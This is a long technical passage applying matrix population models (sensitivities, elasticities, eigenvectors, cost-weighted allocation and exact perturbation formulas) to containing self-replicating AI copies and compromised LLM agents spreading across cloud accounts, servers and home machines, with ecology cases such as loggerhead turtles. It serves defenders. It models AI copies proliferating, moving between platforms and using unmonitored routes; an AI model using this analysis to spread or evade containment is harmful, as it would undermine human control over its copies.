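| Cloud to servers | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.182 |
| Servers to cloud | 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| Servers to servers | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.152 |

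The cloud-to-server route ranks first by sensitivity and the server-to-cloud route ranks last, but they tie for second by elasticity. The cloud-to-server route is 4.5 times as sensitive, but the server-to-cloud rate is 4.5 times as large, so equal percentage cuts to the two rates have equal effects.

Elasticity suits controls that block a share of transfers, such as a filter that stops one attempt in ten, while sensitivity suits controls that lower a rate by a fixed amount. Neither accounts for the resources needed to reduce a rate.

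The choice between fixed and proportional changes has also mattered in the study of ageing. Caswell describes how Baudisch revisited Hamilton's conclusion in 2005. Hamilton had considered mutations that add a fixed amount to the death rate at some age. If a mutation instead changes the death rate by a fixed percentage, its effect on population growth can increase with age, so Hamilton's conclusion no longer follows.

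### Why elasticities add up to 1

Cutting every rate by 1% lowers λ by exactly 1%, because it multiplies the whole matrix by 0.99. The elasticities therefore have to add up to 1. The algebra takes one line:

Σ e_ij = Σ v_i a_ij w_j / (λvᵀw) = vᵀAw / (λvᵀw) = λvᵀw / (λvᵀw) = 1

For each platform, the elasticities of the routes entering it have the same sum as the elasticities of the routes leaving it. For platform i, summing v_i a_ij w_j over all sources j gives λv_i w_i, because Aw = λw. Summing v_k a_ki w_i over all destinations k also gives λv_i w_i, because vᵀA = λvᵀ. Dividing by λvᵀw shows that both elasticity sums equal v_i w_i / vᵀw. For networked agents, both sums are 0.448 + 0.204 = 0.652. The route from a platform to itself counts in both sums, so the sums over the remaining routes are also equal.

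*A General Formula for the Generation Time* (Bienvenu, Demetrius and Legendre, 2013) gives a more intuitive explanation. We can pick a compromised agent at random from a population that settled long ago and trace its line of descent back through the agent that compromised it, the agent that compromised that one, and so on for many generations. The elasticity of a route is the share of steps in this line that used the route. In the example, about 45% of steps went from one networked agent to another and 14% from one isolated agent to another, while 20% crossed in each direction. The shares add up to 1 because every step uses some route. The two crossing shares are equal because a line that leaves the networked agents must return to them before it can leave again.

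Elasticities therefore describe loops as well as single routes. The example has three loops: networked agents compromising each other (a share of 0.448), isolated agents compromising each other (0.143), and the round trip between the two classes (0.409, about 0.204 from each route). A defender can weaken the round trip equally by cutting either of its routes by the same percentage.

*Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (2019) traces the same idea back to Forrester in 1982 in system dynamics, which studies feedback in models of organisations and economies. Researchers in the field calculate how strongly an eigenvalue responds to a change in the strength of a whole loop. In larger networks, a route can belong to several loops, and its elasticity can be divided among them in more than one way. Kampmann's 2012 method deals with this overlap by choosing a set of independent loops.

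### Separating copying from survival

The same sums show whether growth depends more on copying or on survival. Bienvenu and colleagues add up the elasticities of all routes that create new individuals and divide 1 by the total to get the generation time, the average time between one birth and the next along a line of descent. For the teasel, a flowering plant, the four reproductive elasticities add up to 0.344, so the generation time is 2.91 years.

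In the weekly cloud-and-server example, new copies make up both crossing routes and 0.05 of the cloud-to-cloud rate. Their elasticities add up to 0.182 + 0.182 + 0.030 = 0.394, which gives a generation time of about 2.5 weeks. The survival elasticities make up the remaining 0.606. A 1% cut in all copying would therefore lower λ by about 0.39%, and a 1% cut in all survival rates would lower it by about 0.61%.

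However, the same percentage cut in survival can take more work in one place than in another. Lowering weekly survival on cloud accounts by 1%, from 0.75 to 0.7425, requires removing 25.75% of copies a week instead of 25%, which is 3% more removals. On company servers, where half the copies already disappear each week, a 1% cut takes only 1% more removals.

### Routes that are now at zero

A route with a rate of zero always has zero elasticity, because any percentage of zero is zero. Its sensitivity can still be high, since the formula uses only w_j at the source and v_i at the destination. *Amplification of the Net Reproductive Number by Dispersion* (2013) sets out the Perron–Frobenius theorem, by which every entry has a positive sensitivity when all classes can reach one another, even if its current value is zero.

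A constructed example with home machines as a third platform shows how large the difference can be. Each cell gives the weekly rate, followed by its sensitivity in brackets:

| | from cloud accounts | from company servers | from home machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| to cloud accounts | 0.80 (0.640) | 0.90 (0.160) | 0.06 (0.800) |
| to company servers | 0.15 (0.960) | 0.50 (0.240) | 0 (1.200) |
| to home machines | 0.50 (0.096) | 0 (0.024) | 0.70 (0.120) |

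Here λ is again 1.1. The stable distribution is 40% on cloud accounts, 10% on company servers and 50% on home machines, and the reproductive values are 2, 3 and 0.3, respectively. Home machines hold half the copies, but those copies contribute little to later growth because they rarely spread elsewhere.

The route from home machines to company servers has the highest sensitivity in the table, although no copy uses it. It would connect the platform that has the most copies to the platform where each copy contributes most to future growth. If each home copy started 0.05 copies a week on company servers, λ would rise from 1.10 to 1.15. The sensitivity gives a slightly higher estimate, 1.16, because it is accurate only for very small changes. Opening the other unused route, from company servers to home machines, at the same rate would raise λ by only about 0.001.

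A defender can't cut a route whose rate is already zero, so neither route belongs in a list of cuts. But the defender would want to keep the first one closed and find out why its rate is zero. A firewall may be blocking it, or copies may be using it without anyone noticing. The *perturb_trans* function in Rage, a software package for matrix population models, also distinguishes impossible transitions from possible ones estimated at zero. By default it treats every zero as impossible, and users have to list the exceptions.

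Home machines exchange copies only with cloud accounts, so by the balance of elasticities the routes in and out must have the same elasticity, 0.044. Their sensitivities differ, at 0.096 for the route in and 0.800 for the route out. Cutting either rate by 10% therefore has about the same effect on λ, but removing 0.01 from the outward rate lowers λ about eight times as much as removing 0.01 from the inward rate.

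### Calculating w and v for many platforms

Solving for the eigenvectors by hand is impractical with more than two or three platforms. The simplest numerical method is power iteration, which starts with any positive shares, multiplies them by A, rescales the result to sum to 1, and repeats. The shares approach w, and the total before each rescaling approaches λ. Doing the same with the transpose of A, the matrix with its rows and columns exchanged, gives v.

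In the networked-agent example, starting from equal shares gives totals of 1.0750, 1.0907, 1.0923 and 1.0924 in the first four rounds. The error shrinks about tenfold each round because the second eigenvalue, 0.108, is about a tenth of λ.

Power iteration can fail to settle if every diagonal entry is zero, because the shares may keep alternating. With crossing rates of 1.8 and 0.8, for instance, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and −1.2. Adding 1 to every diagonal entry fixes this without changing the eigenvectors. The eigenvalues become 2.2 and −0.2, so the shares settle, and subtracting 1 from 2.2 gives λ = 1.2.

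Two free packages for the statistical language R, popbio and popdemo, do all of this automatically. *Construction and Analysis of Matrix Population Models* (Stubben, Milligan and Nantel, 2024) documents popbio, which has separate functions for λ, w, v, sensitivities and elasticities.

The function in popdemo's *Calculate sensitivity matrix* sets the sensitivity to zero for any route whose transfer rate is zero, unless the user sets the option "all" to TRUE. In the three-platform example, it would print 0 instead of 1.200 for the route from home machines to company servers. The popbio function, documented in Stubben's *Sensitivity analysis of a projection matrix*, keeps the calculated value by default.

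The packages also find v in different ways. popbio inverts a table of all the right eigenvectors. If the table has no inverse, popbio returns missing values and a warning that the matrix is singular, even though the dominant eigenvectors may be usable. popdemo avoids this problem by calculating the eigenvectors of A and of its transpose separately. But it then picks v from the transpose's list using the dominant eigenvalue's position in A's list, and the two lists could be in different orders when two eigenvalues have the same size, as 1.2 and −1.2 do. Checking that v multiplied by A equals λv would reveal a mismatch.

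### Catching a transposed matrix or a wrong eigenvalue

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* puts senders in the columns, as does *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which models how false claims pass from agent to agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* does not, so the two layouts are easy to mix up.

A transposed matrix is hard to notice because it has the same λ and the same diagonal sensitivities, and its elasticities still add up to 1. But transposing swaps w and v, which swaps the sensitivities of each pair of opposite routes. In the cloud-and-server example, a defender would calculate a sensitivity of 1.000 for the server-to-cloud route, instead of the correct 0.222, and work on that route first.

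Three mistakes and the checks that reveal them, with numbers from the networked-agent example, are:

| Mistake | What still looks right | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Transposing the whole matrix | λ and the sum of the elasticities | 100 networked agents lead to 75 networked and 55 isolated agents one step later, instead of 75 and 40 |
| Swapping w and v in the formula | λ and the diagonal sensitivities | The elasticities add up to 1.021 |
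| Using the second eigenvalue | The sum of the elasticities | The eigenvectors contain both positive and negative numbers |

The first check works only if the expected numbers come from the original evidence rather than from the matrix. When the evidence separates survival from copying, the survival rates provide a second check. A copy can be in only one place at a time, so its chances of surviving on the different platforms can't add up to more than 1. Each column of survival rates must add up to 1 or less, though a row can add up to more.

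Column sums also help to check w. *A framework for studying transients in marine metapopulations* (2021) proves that λ is the average of the column sums, weighted by the stable distribution w. The sums in the networked-agent example are 1.15 and 1.00, and 0.616 × 1.15 + 0.384 × 1.00 = 1.092, which matches λ. Using v as the weights by mistake would give 1.081.

A wrong eigenvalue is easier to spot, because when all platforms can reach one another, only the dominant eigenvalue has eigenvectors whose entries are all positive. The second eigenvalue in the example has a right eigenvector of (1, −1.168) and gives both crossing routes negative sensitivities, as if cutting them would speed up growth. popdemo's *Calculate elasticity matrix* warns that the dominant eigenvalue may not be listed first for some matrices, including those in which some platforms can't reach others. Both packages therefore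 look for the eigenvalue with the largest real part. The signs should be checked in R's original eigenvectors, because popbio's sensitivity function makes the entries positive before using them.

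## Turning the ranking into an allocation of effort

Sensitivities and elasticities compare the effects of equal cuts, but equal cuts rarely take equal effort. One rate may take three times as much staff time to lower as another, a control may lower a rate only slightly before it stops having any further effect, and many controls lower several rates at once. Any of these differences can make a lower-ranked rate the better target.

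### The fall in λ per unit of cost

Baxter, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) point out in *Accounting for management costs in sensitivity analyses of matrix population models* that population growth is often most sensitive to adult survival, but changing adult survival isn't always the best way to manage the population. They propose dividing the sensitivity of each rate by its marginal cost, the cost of the next small change in that rate. The money goes first to the rate with the largest result.

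The previous section's example of networked agents (N) and isolated agents (S), where λ is 1.092 per generation, is a simple test case. Suppose that lowering a rate by 0.01 takes 3 units of effort for N to N, 1 for N to S, 1 for S to N and 2 for S to S. These effort figures are invented.

| Route | Fall in λ from a cut of 0.01 | Cost of that cut | Fall in λ per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.0065 | 3 | 0.0022 |
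| N to S | 0.0056 | 1 | 0.0056 |
| S to N | 0.0041 | 1 | 0.0041 |
| S to S | 0.0035 | 2 | 0.0017 |

N-to-S replaces N-to-N as the best target, and N-to-N drops to third place. N-to-N would stay first only if a cut there took less than about 1.17 times as much effort as the same cut in N-to-S, because that is the ratio of the two sensitivities.

The costs have to be for the same kind of change that the measure describes. If 3, 1, 1 and 2 were the costs of lowering each rate by 1%, rather than by 0.01, the defender would divide the elasticities by them instead of the sensitivities. The two crossing routes would then tie for first at 0.204 per unit of cost, followed by N to N at 0.149.

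The plan also changes when a control can reduce a route only so far. Suppose the defender has 5 units of effort, but the filter can lower N to S only from 0.40 to 0.38. That takes 2 units, and the other 3 lower S to N from 0.55 to 0.52. Together, these cuts lower λ by 0.023. Using all 5 units on N to N, the most sensitive route, would lower it by only 0.011.

### Controls that change several rates

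Most controls change several entries of the matrix, and for small changes their effects on λ add up. If θ is the setting of a control, such as the number of staff who close misused accounts, the chain rule of calculus gives

dλ/dθ = Σ s_ij × (da_ij/dθ)

Dividing this by the cost of a small change in θ gives the same value-for-money measure as before.

Taking down compromised networked agents faster lowers every rate leaving N (N to N and N to S). Stricter admission makes networked agents harder to compromise, so it lowers every rate entering N (N to N and S to N). The elasticities add up to 0.652 in both cases, so using either control to cut its rates by 1% lowers λ by about 0.65%, or 0.0071. At the invented costs, either control would lower λ more per unit of cost than the N-to-S filter if a 1% cut cost less than about 1.3 units.

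A 10% cut should lower λ by about 6.5%, to 1.021. Recalculating λ from the new matrices gives 1.021 for both controls:

| | Faster takedown: from N | from S | Stricter admission: from N | from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to N | 0.675 | 0.55 | 0.675 | 0.495 |
| to S | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The match is exact for cuts of any size. Let D be a diagonal matrix with 0.9 for networked agents and 1 for isolated ones. Takedown changes A to AD, and admission changes it to DA. If DAx = λx, then multiplying both sides by D⁻¹ gives Ax = λD⁻¹x. Setting y = D⁻¹x gives ADy = λy, so AD and DA have the same eigenvalues.

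The controls can still differ in cost, and they differ in how they affect an outbreak that has already begun. Starting from 100 compromised networked agents, takedown leads to 103.5 compromised agents in the next generation and admission to 107.5. Starting from 100 compromised isolated agents, takedown leads to 100 and admission to 94.5. So takedown is better against an outbreak already among the networked agents, and admission is better against one still outside them. Later generations grow at the same rate under both controls, but the early advantage remains.

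### When blocking a transfer speeds up growth

So far, blocking a transfer has meant preventing a new copy from starting. But some transfers could be moves, in which a copy starts a successor on another platform and then shuts itself down. If the defender blocks a move, the destination doesn't gain a copy, but the source keeps one.

Suppose that the defender blocks a small number ε of moves from platform j to platform i, per copy on j. This lowers a_ij by ε and raises a_jj by ε. The chain rule gives

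Δλ = −ε (v_i − v_j) w_j / Σ v_k w_k

If the blocked transfers created new copies instead of moving existing ones, v_i would replace v_i − v_j, and blocking them would always lower λ. Blocking moves lowers λ only if a copy has a higher reproductive value at the destination than at the source. If its value is lower at the destination, the block keeps copies where they do better, and λ rises.

In a constructed example, copies multiply by 1.2 per step on platform A and by 0.8 on platform B. After that, 10% of the copies on each platform move to the other. The matrix is

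| | from A | from B |
|---|---|---|
| to A | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| to B | 0.12 | 0.72 |

and λ is 1.105. The next table shows λ after the defender completely blocks one or both routes. For comparison, the last column uses the same matrix but treats every transfer between platforms as a new copy.

| Blocked route | λ if the transfers are moves | λ if the transfers are new copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.105 | 1.105 |
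| A to B | 1.200 | 1.080 |
| B to A | 1.080 | 1.080 |
| Both | 1.200 | 1.080 |

Blocking all movement raises λ to 1.2 because copies on A stay there, where they multiply fastest. Blocking only the moves from B to A slows growth because it keeps copies on B, where they die out.

The matrix is the same in both columns, so the defender can't use it to determine which column applies. The defender needs records of whether the original copy kept running after each transfer. When a route carries both moves and new copies, a small block backfires if the share of moves exceeds v_i/v_j. For the route from A to B, that threshold is 21%.

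Blocking transfers from networked to isolated agents slows growth as long as fewer than 86% of those transfers are moves. This route was the best target after costs, and the choice stands because a networked agent stays compromised after it compromises another. If every transfer on the route were a move, a cut of 0.01 would raise λ by 0.0009 instead of lowering it by 0.0056. In the cloud-and-server example, a server copy has 1.5 times the reproductive value of a cloud copy, so blocking moves from servers to cloud accounts would also speed up growth. A defender can avoid this by both blocking the transfer and removing the copy that tried to move.

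The general result comes from population genetics. Samuel Karlin wanted to know when a rare gene variant would survive in a population divided among several places. Altenberg (2011), in *Resolvent Positive Linear Operators Exhibit the Reduction Phenomenon*, restates his theorem. Let D now be a diagonal matrix of growth factors, one for each place, and let P give the destinations of those that move, with columns that add up to 1. If a fraction m moves at each step, the matrix for the whole population is

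[(1 − m)I + mP]D

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything in place. Karlin proved that λ falls as m rises, provided that every place can be reached from every other and the growth factors are not all equal. In the example, λ is 1.2 without movement, 1.105 when 10% of copies move, 1.053 when 20% move and exactly 1 when half do.

Altenberg extends the theorem to continuous space and to populations that lose some members through movement. Biologists had already found the same pattern, with evolution favouring less mixing, in separate models of migration, mutation and genetic recombination.

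Karlin's theorem applies when all movement is scaled up or down together, so it is a warning against blanket restrictions on movement but doesn't cover a block on one route, such as B to A. It also assumes that growth factors stay constant, but they might change if copies that can't leave a platform crowd it or attract attention.

### Loggerhead turtles

The best-known decision to come from such a ranking is the US policy on shrimp nets, which followed the loggerhead turtle model in *A Stage-Based Population Model for Loggerhead Sea Turtles and Implications for Conservation* (Crouse, Crowder and Caswell, 1987). Nests on beaches were easy to find and protect, but on some beaches the expected increase in nesting turtles had not appeared after 20 or even 30 years of egg protection.

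Crouse and colleagues divided the turtles' lives into seven stages, using data mainly from an island in Georgia. The dominant eigenvalue was 0.945, so the modelled population shrank by 5.5% a year. They then halved survival in one stage at a time, and also worked out how much survival in each stage would have to rise to stop the decline:

| Stage | Annual survival | λ after halving survival | Rise in survival needed for λ = 1 |
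|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs and hatchlings | 67% | 0.91 | impossible, even at 100% survival |
| Small juveniles | 79% | 0.81 | 16% |
| Large juveniles | 68% | 0.82 | 14% |
| Subadults | 74% | 0.82 | 18.5% |
| Mature breeders | 81% | 0.90 | 17% |

The eigenvectors explain why eggs matter so little. Eggs and hatchlings make up about a fifth of the stable population, but each has only a sixth of the reproductive value of a large juvenile. Mature breeders have nearly 600 times the reproductive value of an egg but make up only 0.2% of the population. Large juveniles are fairly common and fairly likely to reach breeding age.

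These eigenvectors give an elasticity of about 0.05 for first-year survival. Survival can't exceed 100%, which is 48% above its estimated value, so fully protecting the eggs would raise λ only to about 0.965.

The case for acting at sea also depended on having a suitable control measure. Turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from shrimp nets, almost eliminated drowning and could protect large juveniles, subadults and adults at once. When Crouse and colleagues raised survival in their model to 80% for large juveniles and subadults and to 85% for adults, λ rose to 1.06. It stayed above 1, at 1.02, even when they also halved first-year survival.

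The researchers still wanted to keep protecting eggs, because their estimates for the youngest turtles and for the age at first breeding were uncertain. But first-year survival affected λ so little that better data on eggs were unlikely to change the main conclusion. They argued against waiting for more data before protecting larger turtles.

The original analysis did not compare the costs of the two approaches. Salomon, McCarthy and colleagues later did so, as an illustration, in *Incorporating Uncertainty of Management Costs in Sensitivity Analyses of Matrix Population Models*. They combined a five-stage loggerhead matrix from *Predicting the Impact of Turtle Excluder Devices on Loggerhead Sea Turtle Populations* (Crowder, Crouse and colleagues, 1994) with cost estimates for olive ridley turtles in India, because they knew of no sea turtle population with both a published matrix and published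 cost estimates.

In that matrix, λ is more than nine times as sensitive to survival at sea as to hatchling survival (0.772 against 0.082). The estimated cost per unit of extra survival ranged from $48,500 to $8.24 million for excluder devices and from $3,000 to $150,000 for nest protection. Nest protection raises λ more per dollar whether we compare the two lowest costs or the two highest.

Nest protection would still not stop the population's decline. Even if every hatchling survived its first year, λ in this matrix would rise only from 0.952 to about 0.97. The marginal rule identifies the best use of the next dollar, but it doesn't show whether a control can take λ past 1. A defender trying to contain AI copies would face the same problem with a cheap control that affects only a small part of their growth.

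### Koalas, oyster drills and weeds

Salomon and colleagues also studied koalas on Snake Island in Australia, where λ was 1.041 and managers wanted fewer animals. This is closer to containment than saving turtles is. Moving koalas to the mainland lowers the island's survival rates, and contraceptive implants lower its birth rates. Each control changes many entries of a nine-stage matrix, so the researchers used the chain rule to find how λ responds to each one.

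A 1% cut in all survival rates lowered λ by 0.0079, and a 1% cut in all birth rates lowered it by 0.0025. But moving a koala cost $300 to $400, while contraception cost $100 to $120. At the midpoints of those ranges, the threefold advantage of moving koalas disappears, and the two controls have almost exactly the same effect per dollar. If one control is at the low end of its cost range and the other is at the high end, the first has about a quarter more effect per dollar.

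For cases like this, Salomon and colleagues suggest choosing the split of money most likely to achieve an acceptable result. If the manager needs only a modest effect per dollar, spreading the money over both controls reduces the risk from one proving expensive. If the target is higher than either control is expected to reach, putting all the money into one gives the best chance of meeting it. They treat the costs as independent and assume that effects grow in proportion to spending, which they consider reasonable for budgets that cover treating about 10% of the koalas.

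Costs reversed the ranking for the oyster drill, a marine snail that eats farmed oysters. Buhle, Margolis and Ruesink (2004), in *Bang for the Buck*, estimated from preliminary data in Willapa Bay, Washington, that the drill population grew by 6% a year. The elasticity was 0.42 for the number of young per adult and 0.17 for adult survival, so destroying eggs looked more effective than removing adults.

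However, eggs were much harder to find. The stable distribution implied about 150 young in eggs for every adult, but repeated surveys at two sites found no more than 10 at one and 25 at the other. An equal percentage cut would therefore take 6 to 15 times as much searching for eggs as for adults. If a 1% cut in adult survival takes 1 unit of effort, adults score 0.17 per unit of effort and eggs at most 0.07. The way to stop the growth with the least effort was to collect only adults until their annual survival fell from 30% to 20%. Oyster growers were already targeting adults.

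Buhle and colleagues calculated that collecting only adults would remain cheapest until a percentage cut in adult survival cost about 1.2 times as much as the same cut in egg production. Their own cost formula gives a threshold of about 0.25. The estimated ratio was between 1/15 and 1/6 (about 0.07 to 0.17), so their conclusion still holds, but with much less room for error than the paper suggests.

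A larger comparison suggests that costs often determine the ranking. In *Prioritizing management actions for invasive populations*, Kerr, Baxter and colleagues (2016) collected matrices, costs and measured effects for 14 invasive plant species. They ranked the available actions by the fall in λ per dollar and tested how well simpler rankings matched. Ranking by cost alone gave 85% agreement and ranking by elasticity gave 53%, compared with the 33% to 50% expected by chance.

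Part of the reason is that costs ranged from one cent to $14,040 per hectare, while the summed elasticities ranged only from 0.07 to 1. In 41% of the cases, elasticity did not distinguish between the actions because they all affected the same life stages. If the costs of containing AI copies vary as widely, a rough estimate of each cost could be more useful to a defender than a more precise matrix.

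Actions that took little effort were not always sufficient, though. Every action lowered λ, by a median of 48%, but only about two thirds brought it below 1. Even that share may be too high, since people rarely report actions that fail.

The managers' rankings matched cost-effectiveness no better than chance. They more closely matched how much each action reduced growth in practice, and 80% of managers also considered something outside the calculation, such as harm to other species or the time an action took. For AI copies, the equivalent harm would include closing legitimate accounts and interrupting useful work. A defender can add these losses to the cost of a control if they can be reasonably estimated.

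### What would change growth and what did change it

A defender can't decide where to direct effort by finding which rate accounted for most of the fall in λ in an earlier outbreak. *Prospective and retrospective perturbation analyses* (Caswell, 2000) explains why. Prospective analysis, which includes sensitivity and elasticity, calculates how λ would respond to a future change in each rate. Retrospective analysis divides a past change in λ among the rates, and its result depends on how much each rate happened to vary.

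Suppose, in a constructed history of the networked-agent example, that the S-to-S rate used to be 0.65 and the N-to-N rate 0.77. They have since fallen to 0.45 and 0.75, and λ has fallen from 1.183 to 1.092. To divide up the fall, multiply each rate's change by its sensitivity, calculated from a matrix halfway between the old one and the new one:

| Route | Fall in the rate | Sensitivity at the halfway matrix | Contribution to the fall in λ |
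|---|---|---|---|
| S to S | 0.20 | 0.391 | 0.078 |
| N to N | 0.02 | 0.609 | 0.012 |

The S-to-S route accounts for about 87% of the improvement because its rate fell ten times as far. But a further cut of 0.01 to that route's rate would lower λ by only 0.0035, while the same cut to the N-to-N rate would lower it by 0.0065. The N-to-S route contributed nothing to the improvement because its rate never changed, although it was the best target at the invented costs.

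A recent rise in numbers can also hide a long-term decline. Roast et al. (2023), in *Hidden demographic impacts of fishing*, studied loggerheads on Boa Vista in Cabo Verde, where nest counts rose between 2013 and 2021. Their model attributed the rise to a temporary increase in the ocean's biological productivity and projected that the population would nearly go extinct if fishing boats kept capturing turtles accidentally at current rates. Hatcheries reduced the risk but could not produce growth on their own, much as in the 1987 analysis. Reducing accidental capture in all fisheries would raise the growth rate by 1.95%.

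Past changes are still useful for estimating what a control can achieve. Caswell notes that a rate with a high elasticity may be difficult or impossible to change. If a rate fell after an earlier intervention, the defender at least knows it can be changed. If it has never changed, the defender has to find out whether earlier controls failed to lower it or nobody tried.

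## Why the ranking misleads when a rate is cut deeply

A sensitivity gives the slope of λ only at the start of a cut. Multiplying that slope by the size of a large cut to forecast its effect treats λ as if it followed a straight line. λ usually follows a curve, and the curves for different routes can bend in opposite directions.

The example of networked agents (N) and isolated agents (S) in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* shows how much this matters. With the paper's invented rates, λ is 1.092 per generation. The next table compares the straight-line forecast with the recalculated λ when a defender fully closes one route and leaves the others unchanged.

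| Route closed | Rate before | Sensitivity | Forecast λ | Exact λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 0.75 | 0.652 | 0.603 | 0.745 |
| N to S | 0.40 | 0.558 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
| S to N | 0.55 | 0.406 | 0.869 | 0.750 |
| S to S | 0.45 | 0.348 | 0.936 | 0.976 |

In the linear forecast, closing N-to-N lowers λ by 0.489, more than twice the 0.223 from closing either crossing route. The exact falls are 0.347 for N-to-N and 0.342 for either crossing route, so almost all of N-to-N's large forecast advantage comes from assuming that λ falls linearly as a rate is cut.

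N-to-N also has the highest rate, so closing it requires preventing more new compromises than closing any other route. Per unit of rate removed, closing a route lowers λ by 0.86 for N-to-S, 0.62 for S-to-N, 0.46 for N-to-N and 0.26 for S-to-S. N-to-N, the most sensitive route, therefore ranks third by this measure.

For modest cuts the forecast is still good:

| Route | Forecast λ, 10% cut | Exact λ, 10% cut | Forecast λ, 50% cut | Exact λ, 50% cut |
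|---|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 1.044 | 1.045 | 0.848 | 0.883 |
| N to S | 1.070 | 1.070 | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| S to N | 1.070 | 1.070 | 0.981 | 0.964 |
| S to S | 1.077 | 1.077 | 1.014 | 1.025 |

When a rate is cut by 10%, the forecast errors are around 0.001. With a 50% cut they reach 0.035, and λ ends up higher than forecast for the two within-class routes and lower than forecast for the two crossing routes.

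### Why the curves bend in opposite directions

The equation for a two-platform matrix explains the pattern:

(λ − a)(λ − d) = bc

Here a and d are the within-platform rates, and b and c are the rates between platforms. Solving for a gives

a = λ − bc/(λ − d)

As λ comes down towards d, the fraction grows faster and faster, so each further reduction in λ requires a larger cut in a. Solving for b instead gives

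b = (λ − a)(λ − d)/c

Both brackets shrink as λ falls, so each further reduction requires a smaller cut in b.

In the example, lowering λ from 1.0 to 0.9 requires cutting the N-to-N rate by 0.19, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 requires cutting that rate by another 0.24. If the N-to-S rate is cut instead, the same two steps require cuts of 0.13 and 0.09. λ is a convex function of a within-platform rate, so its slope flattens as the rate falls, and a concave function of a between-platform rate, so its slope steepens as the rate falls.

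The N-to-N sensitivity is high at first because networked agents make up a large share of the stable distribution w and have a high reproductive value v, meaning each contributes a lot to later numbers. Closing N-to-N lowers the networked share of compromised agents from 62% to 42%. It also lowers a networked agent's reproductive value from 1.17 times to about half that of an isolated agent. By the time the route is closed, its sensitivity has fallen from 0.652 to 0.284.

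Cutting N-to-S has the reverse effect. Fewer isolated agents become compromised, so networked agents, the source of this route, make up a growing share of the population. The reproductive value of a compromised isolated agent also rises, from 0.86 to 1.83 times that of a networked agent. As a result, the sensitivity of N-to-S more than triples, from 0.558 to 1.833.

### More than two platforms

Half of this pattern holds for any number of platforms. *Convexity of the dominant eigenvalue of an essentially nonnegative matrix* (Cohen, 1981) proves that λ is a convex function of the diagonal entries, which are the within-platform rates. The straight line therefore never overestimates λ, even when several within-platform rates are cut at once.

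*Convexity and Log Convexity for the Spectral Radius* (Nussbaum, 1986) also shows that, if every platform can be reached from every other, the forecast is exact only when all the within-platform rates change by the same amount. For example, lowering both the N-to-N and S-to-S rates by 0.10 lowers λ by exactly 0.10. Any other set of within-platform cuts leaves λ above the forecast.

No such rule holds for between-platform rates. Friedland (1981) points out that λ is not in general a convex function of the whole matrix, and gives an example in which λ is the square root of a matrix entry. The same happens when two platforms send copies only to each other. If one crossing rate is 1 and the other is ξ, then λ is √ξ. Halving ξ from 1 to 0.5 lowers λ by 0.29, and removing the other half lowers it by a further 0.71.

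With three platforms, a between-platform rate can bend either way, even within one matrix. In this constructed example, each step is one generation and λ is 1.1:

| | from cloud accounts | from company servers | from home machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| to cloud accounts | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| to company servers | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| to home machines | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The cloud-to-server and home-to-cloud routes both have a sensitivity of 0.40. Based on these sensitivities, closing the home-to-cloud route should lower λ to 1.060, and it actually lowers it slightly further, to 1.049. Closing the cloud-to-server route should lower λ to 0.660, but the exact value is 0.900. This is because copies on home machines almost replace themselves, and once the loop between cloud accounts and servers is broken, λ can't fall below their replacement rate. A defender couldn't detect this difference between the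 routes from the two sensitivities alone.

Mathematicians can say more about some life cycles because of their structure. Kirkland and Neumann (1992), in *Convexity and concavity of the Perron root and vector of Leslie matrices*, studied populations classified by age, and *Convexity and Elasticity of the Growth Rate in Size-Classified Population Models* (2004) extended their work to populations classified by size. A defender can't assume that these results apply to a matrix of platforms, because copies could move between platforms in any order, whereas animals only get older.

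### The cut that brings λ to 1

A defender usually wants to know how far to lower a rate to stop growth, rather than what would happen if a route closed completely. The straight-line estimate of that reduction is the required fall in λ, 0.092, divided by the sensitivity. Setting λ to 1 in the two-platform equation and solving for the rate gives the exact answer. For N-to-N, the equation becomes (1 − a) × 0.55 = 0.22, so a has to fall to 0.60.

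| Route | Cut by the straight line | Exact cut needed | λ after the straight-line cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| N to N | 18.9% | 20.0% | 1.005 |
| N to S | 41.4% | 37.5% | 0.989 |
| S to N | 41.4% | 37.5% | 0.989 |
| S to S | 59.1% | 73.3% | 1.015 |

For N-to-N, the linear forecast is off by only about one percentage point, but that leaves λ just above 1. The expected number of compromised agents would still double about every 144 generations. An observer would struggle to distinguish this from no growth, so the defender might conclude that the plan had worked. For the crossing routes, the forecast calls for a larger cut than necessary, so the defender wastes some effort. The worst case is S-to-S, where a defender who trusted the forecast would stop about a fifth short of the necessary cut.

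Stopping growth takes the same absolute cut in the rate, 0.15, on either of the first two routes, although N-to-N is 17% more sensitive. The percentages obscure this because 0.15 is 20% of 0.75 but 37.5% of 0.40.

This is a coincidence of the paper's numbers. Each isolated agent compromises exactly one agent in total, 0.55 networked and 0.45 isolated. If each networked agent also compromises one, the total number stays constant and λ is 1. Networked agents now compromise 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15 each, so the defender has to prevent 0.15 of those compromises, in either class. With the invented effort figures from earlier, where a cut of 0.01 takes 3 units for N-to-N and 1 for N-to-S, stopping growth would take 45 units by cutting N-to-N or 15 by cutting N-to-S.

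### An exact formula for one route

The two-platform equation doesn't apply to larger matrices, but an exact formula exists for a change of any size in a single entry. Suppose the defender changes a_ij by δ, which is negative for a cut. Let λ now stand for the new dominant eigenvalue and x for its right eigenvector. Only row i of the matrix has changed, so

(λI − A)x = δx_j e_i

where A is the original matrix, I is the identity matrix, and e_i is a column with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Now write G for the inverse matrix (λI − A)⁻¹ and multiply both sides by it:

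x = δx_j G e_i

Position j of this equation is x_j = δx_j G_ji. Dividing by x_j leaves

1 = δ × G_ji

The indices of G are in the opposite order to those of a_ij because a transfer from j to i contributes to lasting growth only if some path leads from i back to j.

Ecologists call this the transfer function approach, which Hodgson and Townley (2004) describe in *Linking Management Changes to Population Dynamic Responses*. It replaces the linear approximation with the exact relationship, as *Methods for exact perturbation analysis* (2010) explains.

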